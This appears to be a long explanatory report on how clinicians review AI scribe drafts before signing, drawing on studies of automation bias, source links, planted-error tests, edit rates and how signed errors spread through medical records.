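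The wording of the question can also affect whether the doctor notices an omission. If he is asked to confirm "Adhesive plasters", he can truthfully click yes even though the draft leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. Asking "Is this the full list of allergies she mentioned?" might remind him of it.

### Designs against signing unread

A doctor who writes something before seeing the draft has an independent version to compare it with. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026) reports a study of this approach at the Yale School of Medicine in May 2025. All 104 first-year students interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then wrote a note without the scribe's draft. After submitting their notes, 47 volunteers received the AI's note of the same encounter and could use it to revise their own. Raters scored both versions on ten elements without knowing which was which.

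Seeing the AI's note made little difference. The clearest change was in the section on the patient's main complaint, where the average score fell from 69.1 to 59.6 out of 100 (P = .05). Only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave the symptom's duration there, which the scoring required, so some students may have cut a correct detail to match the AI's shorter text. The drop may also be due to chance, since the researchers tested ten elements without adjusting for the number of tests.

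Over half of the students (26 of 47) agreed that the AI's note had left out important details, which is probably easier to judge with one's own note to hand. But no group saw the AI's note first, so the study cannot show that writing first protected anyone from automation bias. It also measured the quality of the notes, not how often students caught known errors.

Students also had 48 hours to submit each note, and a doctor who wrote a full note first would have little use for a scribe. A quicker version would ask the doctor for one line before the draft opens, such as the main diagnosis, the allergies and the plan. In the rash call, the doctor might type "plasters, penicillin", and the software could flag that the draft lists only plasters. This can catch an omission only if the doctor remembers the missing fact.

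Blanks, compulsory clicks, planted errors and delays could plausibly help too, but a clinic should test each one on its own staff rather than assume it works.

A blank forces the reviewer to enter something. Axon's Draft One leaves blanks in police reports for the officer to fill. In a clinical note, blanks work best for facts that the scribe could not hear or that would be dangerous to get wrong. But a blank does little to make the reviewer check the rest of the page, and a doctor in a hurry may type "none known" into an empty allergy field just to get past it, which would be worse than leaving it empty.

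Software can also refuse sign-off until the reviewer has opened the source. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, published by Becker's, reports that NYU Langone Health linked every fact in its AI-written hospital summaries to the original note after a pilot in which attending physicians flagged more inaccuracies in AI drafts. The links let clinicians check facts quickly, but the article does not describe any rule that makes them open the links. Such a rule would guarantee only that the passage appeared on the screen. If it applied to every field, it would also teach people to open and close links without reading, so it makes most sense for a few fields where errors are dangerous.

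A clinic can measure how carefully doctors read drafts by planting errors in them. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If a clinic planted one error in every 50 notes, a doctor who signs 25 notes a day would see about 30 planted errors in 60 working days. If she caught 15 of them, her detection rate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 67%. That interval is too wide to rank doctors, but the results might reveal that a whole department barely reads its drafts.

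If a clinic tests doctors by planting errors in drafts, a planted error could reach the record. The software cannot quietly remove the error after a doctor signs off, because the text in the record would then differ from the text she signed. It should keep the draft out of the record, show her the error and require a new sign-off. She would also need to know in advance that the clinic runs these tests.

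Forced delays are the crudest design. A ten-second wait before the sign-off button works would take 200 seconds over 20 visits, about a quarter of the 13 minutes saved, and the doctor could wait without reading the draft. Recording how long doctors take to sign is probably more useful than making them wait. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word note takes 75 seconds to read, so a clinic that finds most such notes signed within five seconds has evidence that doctors aren't reading them in full, and it gets that evidence without slowing anyone down.

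### When an error gets through

An error carries more authority in a signed note than in a draft, and it soon spreads to other records. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) describe how another clinician may copy a signed note forward, a referral letter may summarise it, and billing codes, registries and other AI tools may draw on it. If the dose in the note is wrong, the next medication list may repeat it. Their article is a letter without new data. They point out that copy and paste already spread errors before AI. They want researchers to follow individual errors from the visit through the signed note to later documents and decisions, which a study of drafts alone cannot do.

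In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, published in November, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested what happens when another model reads AI-written text in a patient's record. They added such text to the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, the Boston database that VeriFact also used. Seven language models then summarized each hospital stay from the altered notes.

One experiment added AI summaries of earlier notes to the record. When these made up a quarter of the record, all seven models wrote summaries that overlapped less with the doctors' own than when the record contained the same amount of copied human text. The difference was 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points on a standard measure of word overlap. When AI summaries made up half the record, an AI judge rated the main model's output 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than with copied human text.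 Liu and colleagues call the effect modest, about half as large as the variation between two runs of the same model.

Models that read the AI summaries wrote longer summaries with a smaller share of supported claims. The cause was the content of the AI summaries, not their wording. When a model only rephrased the copied human notes, the later summaries were about as good as before.

In the other experiment, which is more worrying for anyone who signs notes, the researchers added a single unconfirmed diagnosis to an existing note, worded as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis commonly accompanied the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely did. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. When the models repeated the diagnosis, they almost always still described it as a possibility. Standard quality scores did not detectably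 change.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases from the main model and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 reappeared in the later summary, and he considered five of the seven likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. These numbers are small, and results may differ in real charts because the AI text was synthetic and inserted into records that predate AI scribes.

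The models were arguably following their instructions, which were to write only from the notes and to keep any uncertainty as the notes expressed it. A faithful summary could well include a "possible" diagnosis from a signed note. A source link in the new summary would lead to a real sentence in the record, and an automated checker would class the statement as supported. The best chance to catch the error was before it first entered the record.

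After that, errors are fixed by amendment. The AI may propose an amendment as a new draft, but a clinician has to confirm it, and the old version should remain available so that others can see what earlier decisions were based on. In release 5, HL7 distinguishes between a correction, an addition that leaves the existing text unchanged, and a document "entered in error", all versions of which readers should disregard. "Entered in error" would suit a note pasted into the wrong patient's chart.

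Amending the original does not correct copies that have already been sent. Suppose the doctor adds penicillin to the rash patient's allergy list a week late, after the practice has sent a referral to a dermatologist. The dermatologist's copy still lists only plasters. If the software that drafted the referral recorded its inputs in Provenance, the practice can search for every document that used the faulty note and contact the recipients. If someone copied the allergy line by hand, there may be no record of it, in which case the practice has to work out who might have the copy.

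## Whether showing the source helps reviewers catch errors

A source link could help a reviewer or mislead him. If a doctor can click once to hear what the patient said about plasters, he may check an allergy field that he would never have checked if he had to search a six-minute recording. But the link may also make the field look already checked, so that he signs without clicking. There is some evidence for both effects, though most of it comes from members of the public rather than doctors or lawyers.

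To catch an error using a source link, the reviewer has to open the link and then notice that the passage does not support the field. Most experiments measure only one of these steps.

### Passages, full text and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, tested how well people notice errors when they can see the source. They recruited 162 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to check a table that an AI tool had filled in from three news articles about threatened animals. The table had five fields for each article: the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

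The tool's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had the same model write plausible wrong ones and mixed them in until about 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, the wrong location for a study in Scotland was Alberta, Canada. A button beside each answer opened the supporting information. One group saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

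| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Time per answer (correct judgements only) | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

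The last two rows follow from the two above them. If r is the share of right answers that a group accepted and c is the share of wrong answers it caught, then:

- accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3c
- acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting one from the other gives c = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, c is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 40%. The results are approximate because the 30% was an average, but they are consistent with the paper's test, in which the explanation group caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups.

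This barely shows in overall accuracy, because people who accept nearly everything are right whenever the AI is right. The differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance (p = .08). The problem would be even harder to see in a more accurate draft. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and each group behaved as before, the explanation group would still miss six errors in ten but would score highest, at 95%, compared with 90% for the full-article group and 84% for the passage group.

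Irons and colleagues draw on older research on automation to explain the result. Software that finds information for people tends to help them, while software that also recommends a decision makes them less likely to notice its mistakes. The passages left the decision to the reader. Someone checking "Alberta, Canada" saw three paragraphs from an article about Scotland and could tell that something was wrong. Someone with only the explanation had no article to compare it with and could judge only whether it sounded convincing.

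The test, however, put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer. The model's explanations sometimes included objections to a wrong answer anyway. An explanation from a model with neutral instructions, or one shown beside the relevant passage, might do much less harm. The result is most relevant to a drafting tool that justifies its own drafts, since its explanations also support an answer already given.

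The explanation group missed the most errors but was about as confident as the other groups, averaging 4.2 out of 5. It also trusted the AI that had filled in the table more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group and 4.3 in the passage group. The explanations seem to have made the draft look better, even though this group trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

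### Simple and complex fields

The differences between groups also depended on the kind of field. For the location and the technology, which had short factual answers, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. The other three fields needed a list or a summary, and for these, judgements were more accurate with the full article than with the explanation (p = .02). They were also more accurate with the full article than with passages, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .08).

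On complex fields, the explanation group accepted too many answers, while the passage group erred the other way and accepted fewer than the full-article group. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers they could not confirm from only three paragraphs. They made no specific prediction about this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

If this holds for clinical notes, a link to one passage should work well for a dose or a date but less well for a treatment plan or a history, which may draw on many sentences in the source. A reviewer who sees only one of those sentences could delete something true. For such fields, the software should probably show every relevant passage and make it easy to open the full source.

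The percentages may not hold in a clinic or a law firm. The participants were not professionals and had little at stake, and the texts were news articles written for the public. A doctor might spot an implausible dose without opening the source, but would have less patience after the twentieth note. Nearly a third of the answers were wrong, which probably kept people more alert than a mostly accurate draft would. The test also included no omissions.

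The time per answer is a problem even if the accuracy carries over. At 33 seconds each, checking five high-risk fields would take two and three-quarter minutes, about four times the 39 seconds that a scribe might save on a visit. Checking may take less time in practice, because a single sentence from a consultation is quicker to read than the three paragraphs behind the 33-second figure.

Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had hardly used the supporting information, and they replaced participants who did this repeatedly. So their results cover only reviewers who open the source, and can't be used to estimate how many reviewers would open it.

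### How often people open sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often people opened the sources given with AI answers. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Four of its eight answers came with clickable sources. Participants opened at least one source for 318 of the 1,232 sourced answers they saw, or 26%, and 189 of them never opened any.

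They were more accurate when they opened a source, but this doesn't prove that opening it caused the higher accuracy, because careful people may be more likely both to click and to answer correctly.

A rough calculation shows why it matters how often reviewers open the links. Suppose they open 26% of links and catch 81% of the errors behind them, the rate for passages in the CSIRO experiment. The links would then expose about 21% of the errors. Passages that let reviewers catch every error behind the links they opened would raise that to only 26%, while getting reviewers to open every link would raise it to 81%. The calculation combines two different experiments and assumes that people click at random. Reviewers who click mainly on statements that look odd would do better than 21%, but a plausible error, such as an incomplete allergy list, would not attract their attention.

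People may use sources more when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers assessed an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could expand two pieces of evidence for each verdict in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information. They used it less often when the system also gave a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak. They also tended to rely on the explanations if they trusted the system more and on the evidence if they trusted it less.

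No group in that study had to follow links to outside websites, so it cannot show that the layout made the difference. Participants also had up to five minutes for each claim. In a pilot with no time limit, some people concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict, and the researchers changed the task partly to prevent this. People evidently will read sources when that is their task and they are not rushed.

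Surveys show higher rates of checking than click counts do. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots in May 2025. About 95% said they verify answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always do. Reviewing the sources the chatbot supplied was among the most common methods. In separate interviews, one user said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush.

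In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey about generative AI in clinical documentation, health professionals also reported checking a lot, verifying an average of 70% of outputs line by line. Those who trusted the AI more checked less completely, and 64% of all respondents had come across a clinically relevant error. The 70% and the 26% come from different people doing different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure exaggeration. But someone who believes in checking, or whose employer requires it, has an obvious reason to overstate how much they check.

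*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June 2026 review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, helps explain why better figures are scarce. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision), which studies often conflate. All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification. The review gives no overall rate at which people open sources.

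A doctor who corrects a false allergy entry may have opened the source link, remembered the conversation or found the entry odd, and the corrected note looks the same in each case. Checking a source also doesn't always catch the error. In an earlier part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people used ChatGPT in June 2024 while thinking aloud. They checked sources 30 times and in four of those cases still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer.

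General reminders to be careful seem to do little. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another study, telling people where a particular system tends to fail did improve error detection. If an AI scribe often leaves out allergies, a note about this beside the allergy field would probably help more than a general warning at the top of the screen.

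### Whether an unopened link reassures people

The fear that a link makes a draft look checked has some support. One chatbot user interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* said a link made the system seem to have researched its answer. Warren and colleagues also cite the Theta experiment as finding that sources made people more confident and appeared to make the AI's answers more credible.

Yet Blanchard and colleagues report that participants in that experiment also relied less on wrong answers when answers came with sources, while explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. On balance, the links seem to have helped. Since participants opened them only about a quarter of the time, Warren and colleagues suggest in *Show me the evidence* that the benefit may have come more from the reputation of the linked websites than from their contents. A doctor reviewing a scribe's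 note can't rely on the reputation of the source in this way, because the links for true and false statements lead to the same recording.

A much larger experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* tested the effect of seeing source icons without being able to open the sources. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots included source icons, some included a statement of the AI's confidence, and some had neither. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, five times higher than the correct one.

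Answers with source icons did not seem significantly more accurate than answers without them. This is fairly good evidence against a strong version of the fear that showing sources makes people trust answers more, at least when they first see an answer. It is weaker evidence about a doctor who has seen links beside hundreds of correct notes and has gradually stopped opening them.

Participants could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones just by reading them, rating their accuracy at an average of 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5, respectively. A reviewer who only reads a draft and finds it plausible is making a similar judgment, though professional knowledge should help.

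Words may reassure people more than icons do. People rated answers with a high-confidence message 3.77 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence message 3.62, whether or not the answers were correct. The effect was small, but one interviewee explained how a high-confidence message could discourage checking. She took it to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Reviewers could draw the same conclusion from the label "verified" in Parambath and colleagues' click-to-inspect system.

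### Tests with clinicians

Clinicians like having links to the source, as the high usability ratings for Parambath and colleagues' system showed. There is much less evidence that links make clinicians faster or more accurate.

In the heart-failure pilot by Verma and colleagues, eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient's history. For some patients they had only the chart, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the source notes. The summary made no clear difference:

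| | Chart alone | Chart and AI summary | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes | 0.46 |
| Questions answered correctly | 88.1% | 86.7% | 0.42 |

The study had only eight physicians, so it could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Seven of them said the summaries would save them time, but the measured times did not clearly confirm this.

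Physicians who relied on the summary for more questions finished faster, and their accuracy did not suffer. Verma and colleagues treat this as a sign that summaries can speed up chart review. But a physician who answers from the summary does not look in the chart, so the time saved is largely time not spent checking. Skipping that check is harmless when the summary is right. The researchers did not plant errors in the summaries, so the pilot cannot show how many a physician would have caught.

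It does come closest to giving a clinical figure for how often reviewers open sources. When physicians had the summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone, so they consulted the chart for about three in ten. This is weak evidence about links, because physicians reported the figure themselves and the references were not clickable. Some must also have opened the chart to find information missing from the summary rather than to verify what was there.

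The physicians were sensibly selective about when to rely on the summary alone. They did so for 82.7% of answers about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of answers about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm a fact that appears in a summary than to trust that a missing fact is also absent from the record. The same caution would protect the patient with the rash, whose draft contains no mention of penicillin.

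In a smaller study, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, January 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with long-term conditions. Each section appeared beside a chart of the patient's data, so the physicians could compare the two on the same page. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found one minor safety concern. They felt that they saved no time, rating the time and effort saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant the same as writing the report themselves.

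Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". They argue that a doctor who is responsible for a report has to verify all of it however accurate the draft is, so better drafts and better screens cannot save much time. This is plausible, but the study supports it only weakly. It relied on ratings rather than timed reviews, and one physician's ratings were well below the other two's. The researchers also planted no errors, so we don't know whether the physicians checked everything. If they did, patients would benefit, but a clinic that bought the software to save time would be disappointed.

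*CARE* (2026) comes closer to measuring what clinicians catch. It describes software that highlights source sentences whose content seems to be missing from an AI summary. Three clinicians reviewed 25 documents each, reading both the source and the summary and marking important omissions. Without the software's help, they found 50.4% of the omissions in the answer key. Access to the source therefore doesn't guarantee that reviewers will notice what is missing, even when they are looking for omissions.

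With the software, coverage rose to 79.0%, counting both the omissions that the clinicians marked and those that the software flagged. The clinicians' own share rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Much of the benefit would therefore depend on clinicians acting on flags for sentences they had not marked themselves. That may be difficult, because only 17.7% of the flags matched the answer key. The key may have been too strict, since the clinicians independently marked 52.2% of the flagged sentences as important omissions. All three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, which presents the comparison as descriptive.

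### Missing data from tools in use

None of these studies shows what happens on an ordinary working day. A search of two large research archives found no published logs of how often clinicians open source links in the tools they use at work. The search did not cover legal products, so such figures may exist for lawyers.

Vendors could easily collect the data, because their software has to respond to every click on a link, and a hospital or law firm could ask for it before renewing a contract. For fields that later proved wrong, the data could show how often the reviewer had opened the link before signing. That would be more informative than the total number of clicks, which would be of limited use because a doctor might open a link out of curiosity or close it without reading, and he has little need to open one when he clearly remembers the conversation.

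## What clinicians do with drafts before they sign

The best-known test of whether doctors catch errors planted in AI drafts used replies to patients rather than clinic notes, and the doctors missed most of the errors.

### Planted errors in patient messages

For a simulated exercise published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025, Biro and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a drug and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. The other two missed emergencies. One overlooked the signs of a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening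 complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of these errors was missed by 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, epocrates reports, and only one physician caught all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician caught about one-third of the flawed drafts.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, four to eight physicians per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. They had presumably read the draft, so failure to read it cannot explain every miss.

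Afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A doctor who doesn't notice an error has no reason to think less of the software, so a hospital can't use a satisfaction survey to find out which errors its doctors miss.

The test was small, with only 20 physicians and four errors. For an error that 13 of the 20 missed, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 43% to 82%. The physicians may also have missed more errors than they would in practice, because they were answering messages in an exercise where mistakes could harm nobody, and they had no history with the patients. On the other hand, more than one draft in five was flawed, which may have made them more alert than doctors whose tool is nearly always right.

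Doctors at work can also ignore the draft and write their own reply. Physician's Weekly describes a pilot by Garcia and colleagues in the summer of 2023, in which 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the AI drafts and took as long as before to reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that few clinicians in other live pilots used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. An error in a discarded draft never reaches the patient, so a test in which physicians review every draft may overstate the danger. But low use doesn't show that clinicians check the drafts carefully. They may ignore them simply because the drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians write themselves.

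When doctors use a draft, it shapes what they send. In research covered by Medical Xpress (2024), replies that physicians edited were closer in length and content to the AI drafts than to replies they wrote themselves. This influence is harmless if the draft is good, and the physicians often seem to have kept the drafts' educational advice because they found it useful.

### Other measurements of human detection

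An appendix to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects the other published figures its authors could find. The first is from MEDEC, a set of clinical texts with one error or none in each. Two physicians sorted the texts into correct and incorrect. The second is from a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues that tested whether radiologists notice missing words. The third is the result from *CARE*, in which clinicians looked for omissions with the source in front of them.

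| Test | Reviewers | Result | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | About a third of flawed drafts corrected | Patient messages in a simulation |
| MEDEC | Two physicians | 81% and 69% of texts sorted correctly | Also counts correct texts passed as correct |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | 62% of missing words noticed on average (range 42% to 92%) | A reader can see the gap from the text alone |
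| *CARE* | Three clinicians | 50.4% of omissions found | Reviewers knew that they were looking for omissions |

These four percentages measure different things. The MEDEC figures aren't detection rates, because physicians also score a point for correctly passing an error-free text. The radiologists had an easier job than a doctor checking a scribe's note, because a missing word usually makes a sentence read oddly, whereas an allergy list that omits penicillin still looks normal.

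The appendix gives no figure for how often doctors catch an omission when the same fact appears elsewhere in the note, such as a penicillin allergy that is in the history but not in the allergy list. Automated checks nearly always miss these omissions. If doctors miss them too, changing the layout of the note might help more than asking for more careful reading.

The appendix also cites a five-country study, from a single vendor, of AI notes without planted errors. Clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes, and a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have overlooked three-quarters of the flawed notes, or the software may have flagged many things that no clinician would call an error. Nobody can tell which without an agreed answer key, and one is hard to produce. In another vendor's study, ten outside clinicians agreed only fairly well on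 whether an automated flag was genuine. Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know what they changed.

None of the tests in the table had a doctor check a scribe's note of a visit he had just conducted, which is the most common situation in practice. A doctor who was at the visit should do better than a stranger to the case, but these studies can't show how much better.

### What clinicians change in live use

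Hospitals have much more data on how drafts change before sign-off. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, Taylor and colleagues obtained editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians left 143 of these (14.9%) unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. The figures came from the scribe's vendor and, because of technical problems, covered only about one in eight of the pilot's notes.

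British doctors describe a similar spread. In the August 2025 survey by Blease and colleagues, 141 general practitioners used a scribe. Of these, 41% said they correct nearly all of their AI notes, and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. When asked about errors, 44% said they find them in 10% to 30% of notes, and about half considered the errors minor or insignificant. The doctors reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room and when the patient had a complicated medical history.

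To see what the edits consist of, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final notes at the University of California, Irvine. Their sample of 200 edited notes, from September 2024 to August 2025, came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They divided the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more neighbouring sentences, and labelled each edit by its content. An edit could have several labels:

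| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Medical or everyday wording | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Most edits therefore concerned clinical facts, and far fewer concerned style. In one example from the researchers' coding guide, "Keppra one pump" twice a day becomes "Keppra 500 mg" twice a day (Keppra is an epilepsy drug). In other notes, a clinician changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit or corrected the side of the body.

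Many of the changes were additions. A hand surgeon replaced general remarks about an examination with measurements for each finger, and a neurologist expanded a short summary into a detailed assessment of several problems. The doctors may not have said these details aloud, in which case the scribe could not have known them. Another clinician changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, to a suspected drug rash after a negative test. That edit may have corrected the AI's mistake, or the doctor may have learned the result after the visit.

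Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and they did not check the drafts or the final notes for accuracy. Their study is good evidence that doctors change doses, tests and diagnoses in drafts, but it has no information about the errors doctors left uncorrected.

Changes in certainty were rare in that sample, but members of the same team studied them in a larger one. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, analysed 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections from a scribe programme that began in late 2023. They counted hedging terms, such as "likely" and "maybe", in the passages that clinicians had reworded. In 4,803 sections, clinicians added hedging to passages that had none, and in 3,135 they removed all of it. When they replaced one hedging term with another, they most often changed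 "likely" to "possibly".

Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make the wording more tentative. The tendency is probably real but smaller than it appears from the raw counts. The number of hedging terms rose by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, but the reworded passages also grew by 43%, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. The rate therefore rose only from about 2.9 hedging terms per 100 words before editing to 3.0 afterwards. The researchers' list also contained over eight times as many tentative terms as firm ones, and it included ordinary words such as "or" and "if", so almost any longer text would appear more hedged.

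A doctor who changes "due to" to "likely due to" may be correcting a draft that overstated what he said. He may also be hedging for the reason clinicians gave in earlier interviews, which was partly to protect themselves legally. A researcher would have to listen to the recording to tell the difference.

### Why edit rate is not detection rate

The vendor at Davis counted every word that a physician added, replaced or deleted and compared the total with the length of the final note:

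edit rate = words added, replaced or deleted / words in the final note

The edit rate counts all words equally, regardless of clinical importance. In a 300-word note, a doctor who corrects a dose of amlodipine from 5 mg to 10 mg has an edit rate of 0.3%, while one who rewrites 90 words of the history but overlooks a missing allergy has a rate of at least 30%.

The three ear, nose and throat specialists in the Davis pilot edited heavily but had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated. The median edit rate for their specialty was 34.4%, about four times the rate in family practice. That figure comes from only 21 of their notes, which may not be the ones they rated. Still, they were probably rewriting the drafts to suit their way of working, much as the hand surgeon at Irvine did.

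An unedited note is just as hard to interpret. The Davis physicians reported no problems in 68% of the drafts they rated. If those ratings were right, they could have left more than two-thirds of all notes unedited without missing an error, so the 14.9% left unedited is not a sign of carelessness. But that 14.9% could also include every note with a dangerous error. Biro and colleagues knew which drafts in their test contained errors, so they could count every flawed draft sent unedited as a failure, but in live use nobody knows in advance which drafts are flawed.

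Taylor and colleagues reasonably suggest tracking edit rates over time to spot changes in vigilance. If a doctor's average falls from 20% to 2% in a month, he may have stopped reading the drafts, or the vendor may have improved them. The clinic would need to compare some of his signed notes with the recordings to find out.

### How many errors get signed

In a hypothetical clinic, an AI scribe drafts 100 notes, and 31 of them contain one error each. If the doctors catch a third of the errors, they correct about 10 notes and sign about 21 with the error still in them, so review lowers the share of notes with errors from 31% to about 21%.

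The figure of 31 resembles the rate in Fox and colleagues' census of three scribes, and the one-third figure comes from Biro and colleagues' test. Together, these results do not establish that a fifth of signed AI notes are wrong. The census covered consultation notes, most of them with errors that someone could find by comparing the note with the conversation. The physicians in the message test had to recognise a blood clot or ketoacidosis from a patient's description, which takes medical judgement. A doctor could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

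The number of errors per note also matters. The flawed notes in the census averaged about one and a half distinct errors. If each of the 31 drafts had two errors, and doctors had a one-in-three chance of catching each, they would catch both in only about three drafts. The other 28 would still contain at least one error after sign-off, even though the doctors would again have removed a third of all errors.

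Whether doctors catch an error also depends on its type. A doctor would probably notice if the note gave the patient the wrong sex, one of the most common errors in the census, but a missing allergy is easier to overlook. A single average detection rate would hide that difference. If the doctors in the hypothetical clinic caught five out of six errors, about five of the 100 signed notes would still contain one. The published studies are too small and too different from one another to rule out either five or 21 notes with errors.

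### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the usual explanation, and a randomised trial of 44 physicians trained in AI supports it. Those who received flawed AI advice scored 73.3% for accuracy, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The trial tested diagnosis rather than checking a record against its source, but it suggests that training in AI is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice.

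The message test can't separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes because all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts and no comparison group answered the same messages unaided. Some might have mistaken the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without a draft. A plausible explanation in the draft could make this mistake more likely, because a doctor may stop looking for another one. Medical Economics lists this among the possible reasons for the misses, along with burnout and heavy workloads.

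Errors may also be harder to notice when they are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. People tend to check less thoroughly after finding nothing wrong in several drafts, so a more accurate scribe could make its users worse at catching the errors that remain.

A more accurate scribe can still improve the record, even if doctors check its drafts less carefully. Suppose 20 in every 100 drafts contain an error and doctors catch a third of them, so they sign about 13 flawed notes. If a better scribe made errors in only 10 drafts, doctors would sign at most 10 flawed notes, even if they stopped checking. Better drafts lead to fewer signed errors, even without any checking, whenever the error rate falls by a larger proportion than reviewers used to catch. Where reviewers catch nearly everything, a small improvement in the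 drafts could do harm if it made reviewers careless. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not, and the errors that remain in a good draft may be the most convincing.

Time pressure almost certainly matters too, since a doctor who is running late can sign a fluent note in seconds, but none of these studies gave some doctors more time than others to test this.

The delay between the visit and the review is another likely cause. Of the drafts the Davis physicians rated, a quarter were rated more than 21 hours after the visit. A rating is not a sign-off, but the gap shows how late a busy doctor may read a draft. By then he may have seen a dozen other patients. If he has forgotten that the woman with the rash mentioned penicillin, an allergy list with only plasters on it will look complete.

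### When review works

The best result for human review comes from an emergency department in Seoul. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, adapted a small Llama 3 model to draft discharge notes by training it on visits from September 2022 to August 2023. Six physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases without AI. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same 50 cases in a simulated record system.

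One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. That detection rate is far higher than in the message test, but it is based on a single error. The error was also unusually easy for these physicians to catch, because each had recently written up the same patient without a draft. This somewhat supports having doctors write a line or two before they see the AI's version.

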